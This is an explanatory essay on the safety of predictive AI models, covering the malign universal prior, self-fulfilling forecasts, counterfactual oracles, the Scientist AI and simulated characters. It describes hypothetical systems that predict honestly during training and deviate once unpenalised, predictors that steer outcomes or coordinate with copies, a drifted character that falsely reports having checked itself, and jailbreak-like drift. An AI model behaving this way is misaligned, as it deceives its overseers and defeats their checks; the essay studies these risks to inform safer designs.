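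An approximation of the universal prior that includes the attackers' program has to run that program. The attackers would therefore be simulating a world that contains a copy of themselves, and the copy would run far more slowly than the original because most of the computation goes to simulating galaxies and running rival programs. By the time they saw somebody read their output, that moment in their own history would have passed. People who need answers in a reasonable time will also favour fast programs, and a program that has to evolve a civilisation first is extremely slow. So the attackers can influence the true prior but can't reason about it well enough, while the practical methods they can reason about give them no weight.

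A commenter replied with the example of ten experts who advise a government. One expert can guess which signals officials use to decide whom to trust, and exploit those signals, without building replicas of the government and the other nine experts. nostalgebraist answered that small errors in an approximation don't always have small effects. For example, the layer of air that clings to an aircraft wing is very thin, but a model that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

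The expert example shows that one can influence a process without being able to run it. But the attackers must reproduce a particular data stream symbol by symbol, possibly for millions of symbols, before they get a chance to lie. A general idea of their target, such as a good guess about how officials think, would not be enough for that.

Wyeth lists many conditions the argument needs. Adversaria must be simple, have plenty of computing power, and evolve intelligent life soon enough that specifying the right time takes few bits. That life must care a great deal about other universes. Predictoria must be computable and contain something able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice". His post is the most recent of the ten in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited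 in February 2026.

### Applying porby's two clauses

The preference clause rules out preferences that a system has regardless of its input. Solomonoff's mixture as a whole has no such preferences, even if Christiano is right. Different inputs leave different programs in the sum, so which of several rival civilisations dominates may depend on the input. The mixture satisfies the clause for the same reason as porby's machine that contains both InertBot and DevilBot.

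The result depends on whether we count the original mixture or the conditioned one as the predictor. Suppose a laboratory conditions the mixture on all its records and then uses that conditioned mixture to make predictions. If one civilisation's program holds most of the remaining weight, that civilisation's aims shape the answers to the laboratory's later questions. The conditioned predictor could then fail the clause even though the original mixture passes, like porby's thermostat once somebody has set it.

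The rarity clause requires a negligible chance that randomly sampled behaviour is that of a dangerous optimiser. With an empty input, a 16-byte program simulating a world whose inhabitants control the output would contribute a chance of at least 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. That is far too high by porby's standard, which compares the chance to that of guessing a text from its 256-bit hash. To meet that standard, the shortest such program would have to be at least 32 bytes long, and Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes includes lengths both above and below this. In practice nobody would worry about a chance of 3 in 10³⁹, but nobody would consult the predictor with an empty input either. After a realistic input, the chance that such inhabitants control an important prediction is below one in 10¹⁹ by the critic's best guesses and close to 100% by Christiano's.

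Solomonoff induction meets the preference clause, but nobody has shown that it meets the rarity clause. If the argument that the universal prior is malign is correct, Solomonoff induction fails on the inputs for which people would most want a good prediction. It would also fail porby's weaker test for an ideal predictor, which permits errors only if they serve no goal.

porby's own argument survives, because it starts from a stronger assumption. A predictor that already has the correct distribution for every input gives no weight to a program that is about to lie. Solomonoff's predictor only approaches that distribution, and a Bayesian update can't penalise a lie before somebody tells it. A good record of prediction, however long, is therefore not evidence of accuracy on the one input where a hypothesis has a reason to deviate. porby's passage-completion test for goal-seeking has the same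 weakness, because agents who know which predictions matter would complete all of the test passages honestly. The mixture has no motive to deceive the testers, while the beings simulated inside it do.

### Finite networks and simulated inputs

The argument does not carry over directly to neural networks, which can't run a universe for billions of years to predict a word. Even a mild preference for fast programs might defeat it. The speed prior, an alternative to Solomonoff's, adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of a program's running time. Xu thinks this could reduce the attackers' weight but repeats a warning from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that the fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for another program and run it. A search that has to finish quickly may not find an efficient program, and the slower one it settles on could have aims of its own.

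A commenter under Wyeth's post prefers to consider a version of Solomonoff induction limited to programs up to a fixed length and running time. This version is computable and keeps a similar bound on total error relative to any program within the limits. But another commenter pointed out that the limits would normally exclude programs that simulate our universe, because they require far too much computation. The program that predicts best within the limits might then be an efficient general method of prediction, and the error bound doesn't rule out that such a method has goals.

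Training a network does not sum the weights of a list of programs, so the bit counts do not apply to it. The timing problem might still arise. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a learned optimiser that predicts well while training can still alter it, but may stop once it expects no further penalty. It attributes this to the kinds of simple solution that networks favour, which Christiano compares to having the wrong universal prior. Such an optimiser would be a mesa-optimiser, and whether predictive training produces mesa-optimisers is a separate question from any about Solomonoff's sum.

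*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a related worry, that a predictor may come to believe that its inputs come from a simulation. This requires only that the predictor can reason about where its data come from, even if the prior contains no hostile program. One review of Xu's post presents the worry as a fable. Seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, but they don't explain why it finds itself at the centre of events rather than in the position of a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It decides that somebody is simulating this viewpoint because of its importance, and starts fulfilling the simulators' wishes instead of the wizards'.

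The reviewer thinks the same could happen to any powerful system that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. The system wouldn't have to simulate the simulators, only make inferences about them. Another commenter doubted that anyone should be more than 95% confident in such a chain of reasoning, and suggested an AI that stops and asks a person when its hypotheses conflict. Asking would help only if the honest hypothesis keeps a noticeable share of the probability. If it is more than 30 bits behind the simulation hypothesis, the system assigns the simulation a probability above 99.9999999% and doesn't detect a conflict. The reviewer prefers to use hypotheses that describe the world without singling out the predictor's viewpoint, which would remove the simulators' advantage in explaining that viewpoint.

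An ideal predictor is right by assumption, so it would forecast what simulators will do next only if its inputs did come from a simulation. A network trained on fixed text also has some protection against this error, since each intervention it wrongly predicts in the training text raises its loss. But a belief that the simulators will intervene only after training has ended would not raise the loss.

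## Predictions that change what they predict

Honest prediction achieves the lowest expected log loss only if the true distribution q stays the same whatever the predictor announces. If announcing a prediction p can affect the outcome, q depends on p and can be written as f(p), the probability that an event happens after somebody announces p. The ideal predictor's utility function is then incomplete because it does not specify which q to use. porby calls such predictions reflective. Machine-learning researchers call them performative, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, according to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024).

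### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that customers of a certain bank will rush to withdraw their money. If the published figure is 0.5 or more, readers panic and a run happens with probability 0.95. If it is below 0.5, they stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.05. Forecasts of 0.95 and 0.05 are therefore both perfectly calibrated, and each has an expected log loss of 0.29 bits. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast, even though publishing 0.95 will probably ruin the bank.

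A forecast is a fixed point if it is correct once announced, so that f(p) = p. The bank example has two fixed points. A shop that orders as many loaves as it expects to sell has many more. If a hundred customers want bread, any forecast up to a hundred comes true, and a forecast of fifty looks perfect even though half the customers go without. A language model that predicts its own choice between heads and tails has infinitely many, because whatever probability it gives to "heads" is the probability that it will answer "heads".

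There may also be no fixed point, in which case every possible forecast is wrong once announced. For example, a forecast of 0.5 or more for a bank run might lead the government to guarantee deposits, which cuts the chance of a run to 0.05, while a lower forecast leaves the chance at 0.95.

Abram Demski explored these problems in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a forecasting machine built to be accurate that ends up interfering with the world. Such a machine does not need goals concerning banks or share prices. If it seeks only the best score, it will favour fixed points where the outcome is easy to predict. For example, the model choosing between heads and tails loses one bit if it gives each a probability of one half, and nothing if it always predicts heads with certainty.

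### Forecasts that score best when they are wrong

Even a single fixed point doesn't guarantee an honest forecast. Suppose announcing a forecast of p makes an event's probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.6, but some other forecasts score better. The table splits the expected log loss, in bits, into the entropy of the outcome and the divergence of the forecast from the true probability.

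| Announced probability | True probability afterwards | Entropy | Divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

On fixed text, a predictor can reduce only the divergence. Here a higher forecast also makes the outcome less uncertain, and up to about 0.82 the fall in entropy raises the expected score more than the loss of accuracy lowers it. A predictor that maximises its expected score therefore announces 0.82 for an event that then has a probability of 0.71. Under the quadratic score, another strictly proper rule, it would announce a probability of 1 for an event that would then have a probability of only 0.8.

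The numbers in this example are not unusual. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule fails in some case where the fixed point is unique and the world dampens the forecast's influence. It also shows that if the response f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one, no forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is both optimal and a fixed point. The table illustrates why. The divergence is at its minimum at a fixed point, so a tiny change in the forecast barely increases it. The same change usually has a larger effect on the entropy, so a small move in one direction improves the score.

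The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the world. For the quadratic score and two outcomes, a bound from Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most the maximum slope of f times the forecast's distance from one half. If the maximum slope is 0.5, the gap can't exceed 0.25. They also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's list of probabilities and the true one was 0.10.

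Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. If there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, some proper scoring rule makes the error as small as we like. But the penalties under such a rule vary enormously across the range of probabilities. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 but only a few cents near 1/2, and an AI trained with the rule might predict much worse near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

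Their own version of the bank run shows both problems. The probability of a run is a smooth function of the forecast, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected log loss, 0.47 bits. A predictor free to depart from the fixed points can reduce its expected loss to 0.43 bits with a forecast near 0.1, or to 0.36 bits with a forecast of about 0.97. The higher forecast makes the actual probability of a run about 0.94, so a predictor that maximises its log score both exaggerates the danger and helps to cause the run.

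### Keeping the target still

The predictor misreports because it chooses p and f(p) together. Oesterheld and colleagues also study procedures that hold the outcome distribution fixed while choosing the forecast. In repeated risk minimisation, which they take from Perdomo and colleagues, a predictor announces a forecast, observes how often the event happens, and uses that frequency as its next forecast. In the example with the single fixed point, a first forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.55, then 0.575, approaching 0.6. The procedure never rewards the predictor for making the event more likely.

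If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the process reaches. In the newspaper example, a first forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.95 and one of 0.4 leads to 0.05, and the bank's survival depends on which of these is reached. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such a system could be safer because it doesn't optimise its choice of fixed point for anything. That is a reasonable claim about what the system optimises for, but the lack of a goal doesn't make a bad fixed point any less likely.

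### The minimally collapsed distribution

porby also requires an ideal predictor to be neutral between continuations that fit the input equally well. *One path to coherence* describes it as sampling from the "minimally collapsed" distribution, where collapse means that the predictor concentrates probability on one of the possibilities that its input leaves open.

A commenter suggested that porby was describing the principle of maximum entropy, which means picking the most spread-out distribution that fits everything one knows. porby replied that this would not be enough, because the predictor's information includes the fact that its own output matters. If the newspaper's predictor already has information implying that it will announce 0.95, the most spread-out distribution that fits this information gives a run a probability of 0.95. Maximum entropy therefore doesn't prevent the predictor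 from choosing 0.95. Picking the fixed point with the highest entropy doesn't help either. In the newspaper example the fixed points tie, and in the smooth version the rule picks 0.6, which makes a run six times as likely as the fixed point at 0.1 does.

porby instead defines the minimally collapsed distribution by a counterfactual. It is what the model would output if it did not know that the outcome depended on its own output. The model may still know that the outcome depends on *some* prediction, but it treats the predictor as unknown and has to consider all the predictors that might be in that position. If it thinks 40% of them would announce 0.5 or more, it gives a run a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41.

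If the newspaper prints that figure, readers stay calm and the true probability is 0.05. Publishing the minimally collapsed forecast thus makes it badly wrong, which conflicts with porby's assumption that an ideal predictor is always well calibrated. The conflict is milder for a language model whose readers see only the sampled text. The model could give 40% probability to an article predicting a run and 60% to one predicting calm, and whichever article readers see, its prediction would tend to come true.

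porby had first tried another definition, in which the predictor passes the question to a counterfactual version of itself. This second version predicts what the original will output, on the assumption that the original follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by the effects it causes. porby soon added that this was probably wrong, without explaining why. One difficulty is that an announcement causes the bank run in a perfectly ordinary way, so a causal decision theorist would still take that effect into account.

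porby acknowledges that the surviving definition has a gap, because any choice that *all* possible predictors would make remains in the distribution. If the newspaper's predictor comes to believe that every predictor in its position reasons exactly as it does, then either all of them announce 0.5 or more or none do, and the two original fixed points return. porby worries that predictors might cooperate acausally, coordinating without contact because each expects the others to reason in the same way. If they all shared some aim, they could all pick the fixed point that served it. porby sets this possibility aside for the ideal. For a real system, he recommends training in an additional bias that controls reflective predictions more directly, which he expects to be feasible.

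The requirement does not follow from prediction; porby adds it for the sake of safety. One could argue that it does follow, because if predicting means updating on the input, then a predictor's own choice of output is not evidence and should not influence the result. But a Bayesian who knows that readers will react to a forecast has relevant evidence about the outcome, and porby's counterfactual requires the predictor to ignore part of it. Log loss gives no reason to do so. In the newspaper example, the minimally collapsed forecast even has a higher expected loss than either fixed point.

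It is also less likely to emerge on its own than the rest of the ideal. *One path to coherence* concedes in a footnote that the pressure towards purely conditional preferences is weaker for reflective predictions. When several answers are equally accurate, preferring one of them conflicts with very little.

### Answers that nobody reads

An older proposal removes the influence altogether. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that most question-answering AIs would be motivated to manipulate their users. Their counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as though nobody will ever read it. (Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can contain.)

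*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism, in which a subsystem occasionally triggers an erasure event and withholds the oracle's answer from the users. These events let the designers make the oracle give the best prediction for a world in which nobody sees its answer. For example, they could erase one answer in a hundred, chosen at random after the oracle has answered, and score only those. If a bank run has a probability of 0.1 on days when the newspaper publishes no forecast, the best answer is 0.1, whatever effect published forecasts have on the bank. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two linked worlds, one real and one counterfactual. The real world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing it.

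Unlike porby's ideal, this design doesn't require a predictor that is indifferent to its score, because even a system that strongly optimizes for a high score gains nothing from a self-fulfilling prophecy. The two counterfactuals also give different answers. In the newspaper example, porby's predictor gives 0.41 because it still assumes that somebody will read a prediction, while the oracle gives 0.1 because it assumes that nobody will.

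The oracle's answer is more useful for warnings. If we ask which disasters to prepare for, we want to know what will happen if nobody prepares, so that we can prevent it. But the oracle can't tell investors what a share price will be after they read its answer. Training is also slow, because erasing one answer in a hundred means asking a hundred questions for each scored example. *Counterfactual Planning* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. This avoids wasting answers, but the system then depends on that model to correctly predict a world without its answers.

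The incentive can return if several copies answer the same question. One copy's erased answer is scored against what happens after people read the others' answers. If each copy expects the others to answer as it does, they could all give the same self-fulfilling prophecy. This is a practical version of porby's worry about choices that all predictors share.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed the Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents that plan and pursue goals on their own. Its central component is a predictor that takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true.

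The main safeguard is a requirement called consequence invariance, which forbids any training signal that depends on what a prediction causes. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who has to predict a result. He can guarantee he is right by predicting a defeat and playing badly. Consequence invariance aims to ensure that training never rewards a predictor for making its own predictions come true in this way.

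The requirement alone does not determine what to announce about the bank. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that accounts for it could choose self-fulfilling outputs. To solve this, they ask the predictor only conditional questions, such as what the probability of a run would be if it were to output q. In the newspaper example, the right answer is 0.05 for any q below 0.5 and 0.95 otherwise. Each question has a single right answer because it specifies the announcement.

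Someone still has to choose q. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If this means choosing the fixed point with the highest entropy, it again gives 0.6 in the smooth bank example, so choosing q without regard to consequences can still lead to a bad outcome.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice to the scaffold, the conventional software around the predictor. The scaffold selects among fixed points by explicit criteria that people can audit. These may include safety, so it could publish 0.05 because the bank is likely to survive under that forecast. If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can look for the forecast that comes closest to being one. In the example of the government guarantee, that is a forecast of about 0.5,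 which is still wrong by 0.45. The scaffold also uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of certain harms, and returns no prediction if the increase is too large.

The complete system thus prefers some outcomes to others, as its designers intend. By porby's definition, the predictor could be goal agnostic even though the predictor and scaffold together are not. This is close to the arrangement porby recommends, a disinterested predictor inside ordinary software. It is also more practical than the minimally collapsed distribution, because people can read the rule that selects between a calm day and a bank run.

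Working out what would happen "if you were to output q" is difficult. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, the probability of any result *given* that it takes the ten is zero divided by zero. Adding a little uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. For example, if the agent would take the ten only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it would expect other things to go wrong when it took the ten. Bengio and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by treating the announcement as an intervention, a value set from outside, instead of as evidence about the predictor. But the training data cannot include any effects of the finished predictor's announcements, so its answers rely on causal knowledge from other cases. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of these answers an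 open problem.

The scaffold will also use only one of the values of q it asks about, so nobody can check the other answers. Economists have studied the same problem with advisers who forecast the result of each available action. According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that such forecasts can't in general be used to take the best action, because the adviser has an incentive to misreport. Later work showed that a decision-maker can get accurate forecasts by sometimes picking at random, with some chance of picking each action. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead makes several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. If a predictor's score is its own log score minus its rival's, a more predictable outcome raises both log scores equally, so the predictor gains nothing by steering towards one. The Scientist AI never trains on the results of its own announcements, so it has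 no such incentive to misreport, but it gets no correction from those results either.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm with more than a set probability even with the scaffold's checks in place. They sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training makes some predictors more likely than others. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a billion.

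The inequality is sound, but its usefulness depends on the sizes of C and R, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a difficult harm requires many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance, and that C is small because training with consequence invariance does not select for such errors. A learned goal that happened to lower the training loss would make C larger, and the theorem assumes a limit on C instead of deriving one. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, or several predictors that interact.

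Retraining could reintroduce some influence, because consequence invariance applies to each training run separately and developers may add the observed effects of one predictor's forecasts to the next predictor's training data. If successive predictors learned only how often bank runs had happened, this would amount to repeated risk minimisation. A series that began with a forecast of 0.6 for the bank would settle at 0.95, although training had never rewarded a predictor for causing a bank run. The conditional questions should prevent this if the predictor has learned to distinguish the effect of earlier forecasts from other causes.

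### A predictor inside the world it predicts

Solomonoff induction has a more basic problem with reflective predictions. Its hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute the universal prior. Suppose the newspaper gets its forecasts from Solomonoff's predictor. The bank's fate then depends on the predictor's output, which no program can compute. So none of the hypotheses is the true law, even if one happens to match what the bank does.

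The bound on total log loss relative to any computable predictor still holds, but other guarantees fail. *Embedded Agency* warns that if the true hypothesis is missing, the predictor's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may misidentify causes. Calibration matters most here, because porby's argument that a predictor has no hidden goal relies on it.

Problems also arise without unlimited computing power. A computable predictor that tried to model its world in full detail would need a complete model of itself, which would have to contain another complete model, and so on. Two predictors that each try to predict the other by running it never finish. *Embedded Agency* also describes someone mapping the route of an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so any map that commits to one route will be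 wrong.

Reflective oracles address these cases by randomising. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, including questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program prints each digit half the time. The two digits are then equally likely, so neither answer contradicts the facts.

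Reflective oracles guarantee that a consistent answer exists, but they don't determine which one to give. In the newspaper example, readers could ask the oracle whether a run is more likely than not, and panic if it answers yes. An oracle that always answers yes is consistent, because the run then has a probability of 0.95. An oracle that always answers no is also consistent, and so is one that answers at random, which makes the probability exactly one half. Replacing Solomonoff's programs with programs that can use such an oracle lets a predictor represent a world containing itself, but porby would still have to add neutrality.

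Several researchers have used reflective oracles to extend Hutter's AIXI agent to worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. Cole Wyeth, Hutter and others continued this work in 2025. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on it and makes each of the agent's hypotheses describe a whole universe, including the agent itself and any others. The agent therefore has to predict its own actions as well as its observations. If the prior gives the true universe some weight, a condition known as a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the truth.

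Finding a prior that meets this condition is difficult when every agent is modelling the others. Meulemans and colleagues construct one that includes all computable universes and gives more weight to simpler ones. With reflective oracles, it meets the condition even for uncomputable agents. The result repairs the theory of an ideal predictor that is part of the world it predicts, but nobody could run these agents because, like AIXI, they need unlimited computing power.

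Their results also make porby's concern about shared choices harder to dismiss. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same program can describe both. A prior that favours simplicity therefore leads an agent to treat its own actions as evidence about what others will do. Meulemans and colleagues apply this to a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI. Each copy would do better by defecting if the other's choice were fixed, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will cooperate, even though neither can affect the other's choice.

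That is welcome between two agents who would otherwise harm each other, but the same reasoning could lead two predictors that share a preference about the bank to both announce the forecast that brings about the outcome they prefer. An ideal predictor has no such preference, so knowing that its copies will answer the same way gives it no reason to change its answer.

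## Agents that appear inside predictions

An ideal predictor has no preferences about the world, but most of the text it predicts comes from people who do. Given the first half of a blackmailer's letter, it continues the letter as the blackmailer would. porby's main example of this is chess.

Suppose the input is the record of a game in which White has a rating far above any human's, and it is White's turn. The likeliest continuation is a very strong move, though no stronger than the record implies. Ordinary software plays that move on a real board, adds the human opponent's reply to the record and runs the predictor again, until White wins. White is a simulacrum, and porby agrees in the *FAQ* that it is useful to describe White as having preferences about the board, because this leads an observer to expect strong moves instead of blunders or irrelevant text. But porby doubts that even White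 cares deeply about winning, and thinks White is probably closer to "an oddly shaped machine trying to reproduce a chess game log".

The optimiser described earlier, which has unlimited computing power and searches for ways not to lose to a human, also wins, and its game may match the predictor's move for move. But if the opponent gets up to switch off the power, the optimiser will favour actions that stop him, because without power it would lose on time. For the predictor, a record that breaks off is an ordinary continuation, since players abandon games quite often. porby's general point is that two systems can look the same on one task and still behave very differently on other inputs.

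porby accepts that, with the same computing power, somebody could also get the ideal predictor to output the searching machine's most destructive actions. But they would have to supply an input that makes those actions the likely continuation, whereas the search finds them by default, given almost any goal that leaves out something important.

### What the two levels separate

Following dangerous instructions is just as harmful when the goal behind them exists at the trajectory level rather than the model level. But if the goal exists only in that trajectory, there is reason to expect that the model's next text, on another subject, will not serve the same goal.

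A commenter on *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argued that a character's preferences should matter little compared with everything else the model predicts, as long as no prompt keeps the model playing one character for a whole task. But people who want a long task done will often want the model to stay in one character, so the argument is weaker for such tasks.

porby's claim that an ideal predictor has "no greater coherence" to reach also covers only the model. A simulacrum can have muddled goals, notice that they conflict, and settle on one of them. It can plan as well, because everything it writes becomes part of the input for later steps and so serves as its memory. The *FAQ* concedes that strong optimisation applied to simulacra without extreme care would probably end badly.

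A character can also change without anyone intending it. porby treats the agent implied by the text after each new token as the successor of the agent implied before it, so a long text produces many successors. *Using predictors* describes a professional question-and-answer service that drifts into the voice of an obsessive stalker, and describes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) as a faster version of this drift. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently changing the character, only 37% of texts would still have the original character after 10,000 tokens.

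porby's remedy is to insert regular reminders to look for errors and correct them. A driver with a map can take fifteen wrong turns and still arrive, provided he keeps checking the map. Suppose a reminder every 1,000 tokens catches and reverses nine shifts out of ten. The share of texts on course at the end then rises from 37% to about 91%. This assumes that the drifted character responds to the reminder as the original would have. A character that has become hostile might write that it has checked and found nothing wrong, and porby says that a reminder of this kind would not be robust on its own.

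### Predicting a source can be harder than being it

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a system trained to predict human text could become more capable than the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. Whoever made the list started with the text and quickly computed the hash. A predictor reads the hash first, so to predict the text it has to work backwards from the hash, which nobody knows how to do for a good hash function.

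Suppose each text is a random password, one of 2⁶⁰ possibilities, and only one of them fits the hash. The true distribution then puts all of its probability on that password, so an ideal predictor has a log loss of zero. A predictor that cannot reverse the hash has to spread its probability over all the possibilities, which gives it a log loss of 60 bits on every entry. The training loss can therefore keep falling long after the predictor matches the abilities of the person who made the list.

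Less contrived text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists write the results section of a paper by reporting what they observed, but a predictor has to infer the results from the preceding text. People can spend days polishing a passage, while a language model has a fixed amount of computation to predict each token. Mistakes are also harder to predict than to make. If a woman regularly forgets to carry the one when she adds, a predictor needs to know both the right sum and how she gets it wrong. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress whose ability to reproduce a person's errors doesn't show that she is equally error-prone.

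Yudkowsky then called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human, and several reviewers objected. One pointed out that being human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people are better at it. Another said the argument compares a task that nobody may ever do perfectly with the level people actually reach. One critic says Yudkowsky fell back in the comments on the narrower claim that human ability is not enough to do the predictor's task, and the critic accepts that claim.

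The narrower claim is enough to show that predictive training still rewards improvement beyond the human level, but not that a network will keep improving. Reversing a good hash function is a poor example of what a network might learn, because a method that almost works predicts the password no better than guessing, so gradient descent has no gradual improvement to follow.

Before language models became prominent, alignment researchers debated whether a system must be able to plan in order to predict people who plan. One side argued that it must, and concluded that its builders first need a theory of good planning. The other side replied that engineers build systems to predict all kinds of things without fully understanding those things, and that a rough model of a person predicts most of what that person does.

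The argument for planning is stronger when the person being predicted thinks for a long time. Suppose a mathematician spends two weeks on a problem by breaking it into parts. A predictor with limited computing power cannot simulate her brain, so it has to break the problem into useful parts itself. Choosing which thoughts are worth having is already a kind of planning. The participants came to agree that training could produce this ability without anyone designing it, but they still disagreed about whether people could make such a predictor safe without understanding how it plans.

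One participant suggested that the predictor might be excellent at making plans but mediocre at working out what the person wants, so it would occasionally output a skilful plan for the wrong goal. An ideal predictor never makes this mistake, but porby's weaker test allows errors that contain no goal-seeking bias. If the predictor mistakes one author's aim for profit and another's for revenge, its errors need not favour any goal overall, so it could pass the test even though some of its plans were dangerous.

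### Asking for more than the data contain

A predictor can be more capable than any of its characters without this ever being visible in its output. To get a strong performance, the user needs an input that a strong performance would plausibly follow. This is fairly easy in chess, because many game records include ratings and chess programs have played millions of games above the human level.

If the input is "The following treatment cures Alzheimer's disease:", an ideal predictor returns what usually follows such words, and most people who have written them were wrong, lying or writing fiction. The predictor may have enough information to work out a better treatment, but that treatment is not the likely continuation. Adding a sentence about a successful clinical trial helps only somewhat, because fraudsters and novelists write such sentences too, so the sentence doesn't establish that the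 treatment worked.

*Using predictors* proposes training the model on texts with labels that describe them. porby models this on decision transformers, which learn from records labelled with the reward still to come. In chess, the label works as a skill level, which the user can set to any level found in the data. porby says such a model can even play "a bit beyond" its best examples, because it has learned what playing better means. That is evidence of some extrapolation, but it gives no reason to expect a model trained on existing medicine to produce an unknown cure.

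The labels also have to separate qualities that people tend to confuse, such as niceness and correctness. A model trained on the sum of those two scores can score highly with charming falsehoods. If each quality has its own label, a user can ask for an answer that is very nice and almost entirely wrong. porby's sample answer is a cheerful explanation that dolphins have thumbs inside their flippers and never built a civilisation because they can't swim. To write this on request, the model must have learned to tell the two qualities apart.

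Software can check answers in arithmetic, many simulations, and parts of programming and mathematical proof, so it can generate unlimited labelled examples of correctness in those areas. porby expects a model trained on these as well as on human text to form a sharper concept of correctness. The important uncertainty is whether that concept would carry over to questions about Alzheimer's disease, where no program can check the answer. The model might instead learn that "correct" means "what such a program would accept".

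*Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 analysis by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, treats language models as predictors of the world and examines how to choose inputs that lead to useful and safe output. It identifies a danger in asking them for very good work, because the most likely author of such work may be another AI. Suppose that AI systems write 1% of medical papers in the predicted future, and that 10% of their papers contain a real cure, compared with 0.01% of papers by humans. AI systems would then have written about 91% of the papers with a real cure. If some of those systems have goals of their own, the predictor may faithfully reproduce a paper that serves those goals, without the user knowing that the predicted author is an AI.

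Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend conditioning on details that suggest a human author, and think this could safely yield human-level or slightly superhuman work. One way is to date the document to a time before powerful AI existed. But an accurate predictor weighs the date against everything else in the input. If a paper dated 2015 describes a cure for a disease nobody could cure that year, the cure is evidence that the date is false. Keeping the predicted author human therefore becomes harder as users ask for work further beyond what humans have done.

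### Staying close to a trusted imitator

Developers can also get more capability by training a predictor further with reinforcement learning. They penalise the resulting agent for moving away from the original predictor, usually in proportion to the KL divergence between the two, to keep it from doing something strange to get reward. If the predictor has learned to imitate trustworthy people, the agent should then not do anything those people wouldn't do.

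Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this restraint is unreliable when the predictor is a Bayesian imitator, which learns the trusted behaviour by weighing hypotheses about it. Their proof uses the same dominance property as Solomonoff's convergence theorem, but here the property helps the agent.

Suppose an agent may diverge from the trusted behaviour by at most 30 bits in total, and the trusted person has a one-in-a-million chance of selling customers' private data on any given day. If developers could measure the agent's divergence from the person herself, each sale would add about 20 bits. Selling data every day for a hundred days would add about 2,000 bits, far over the limit.

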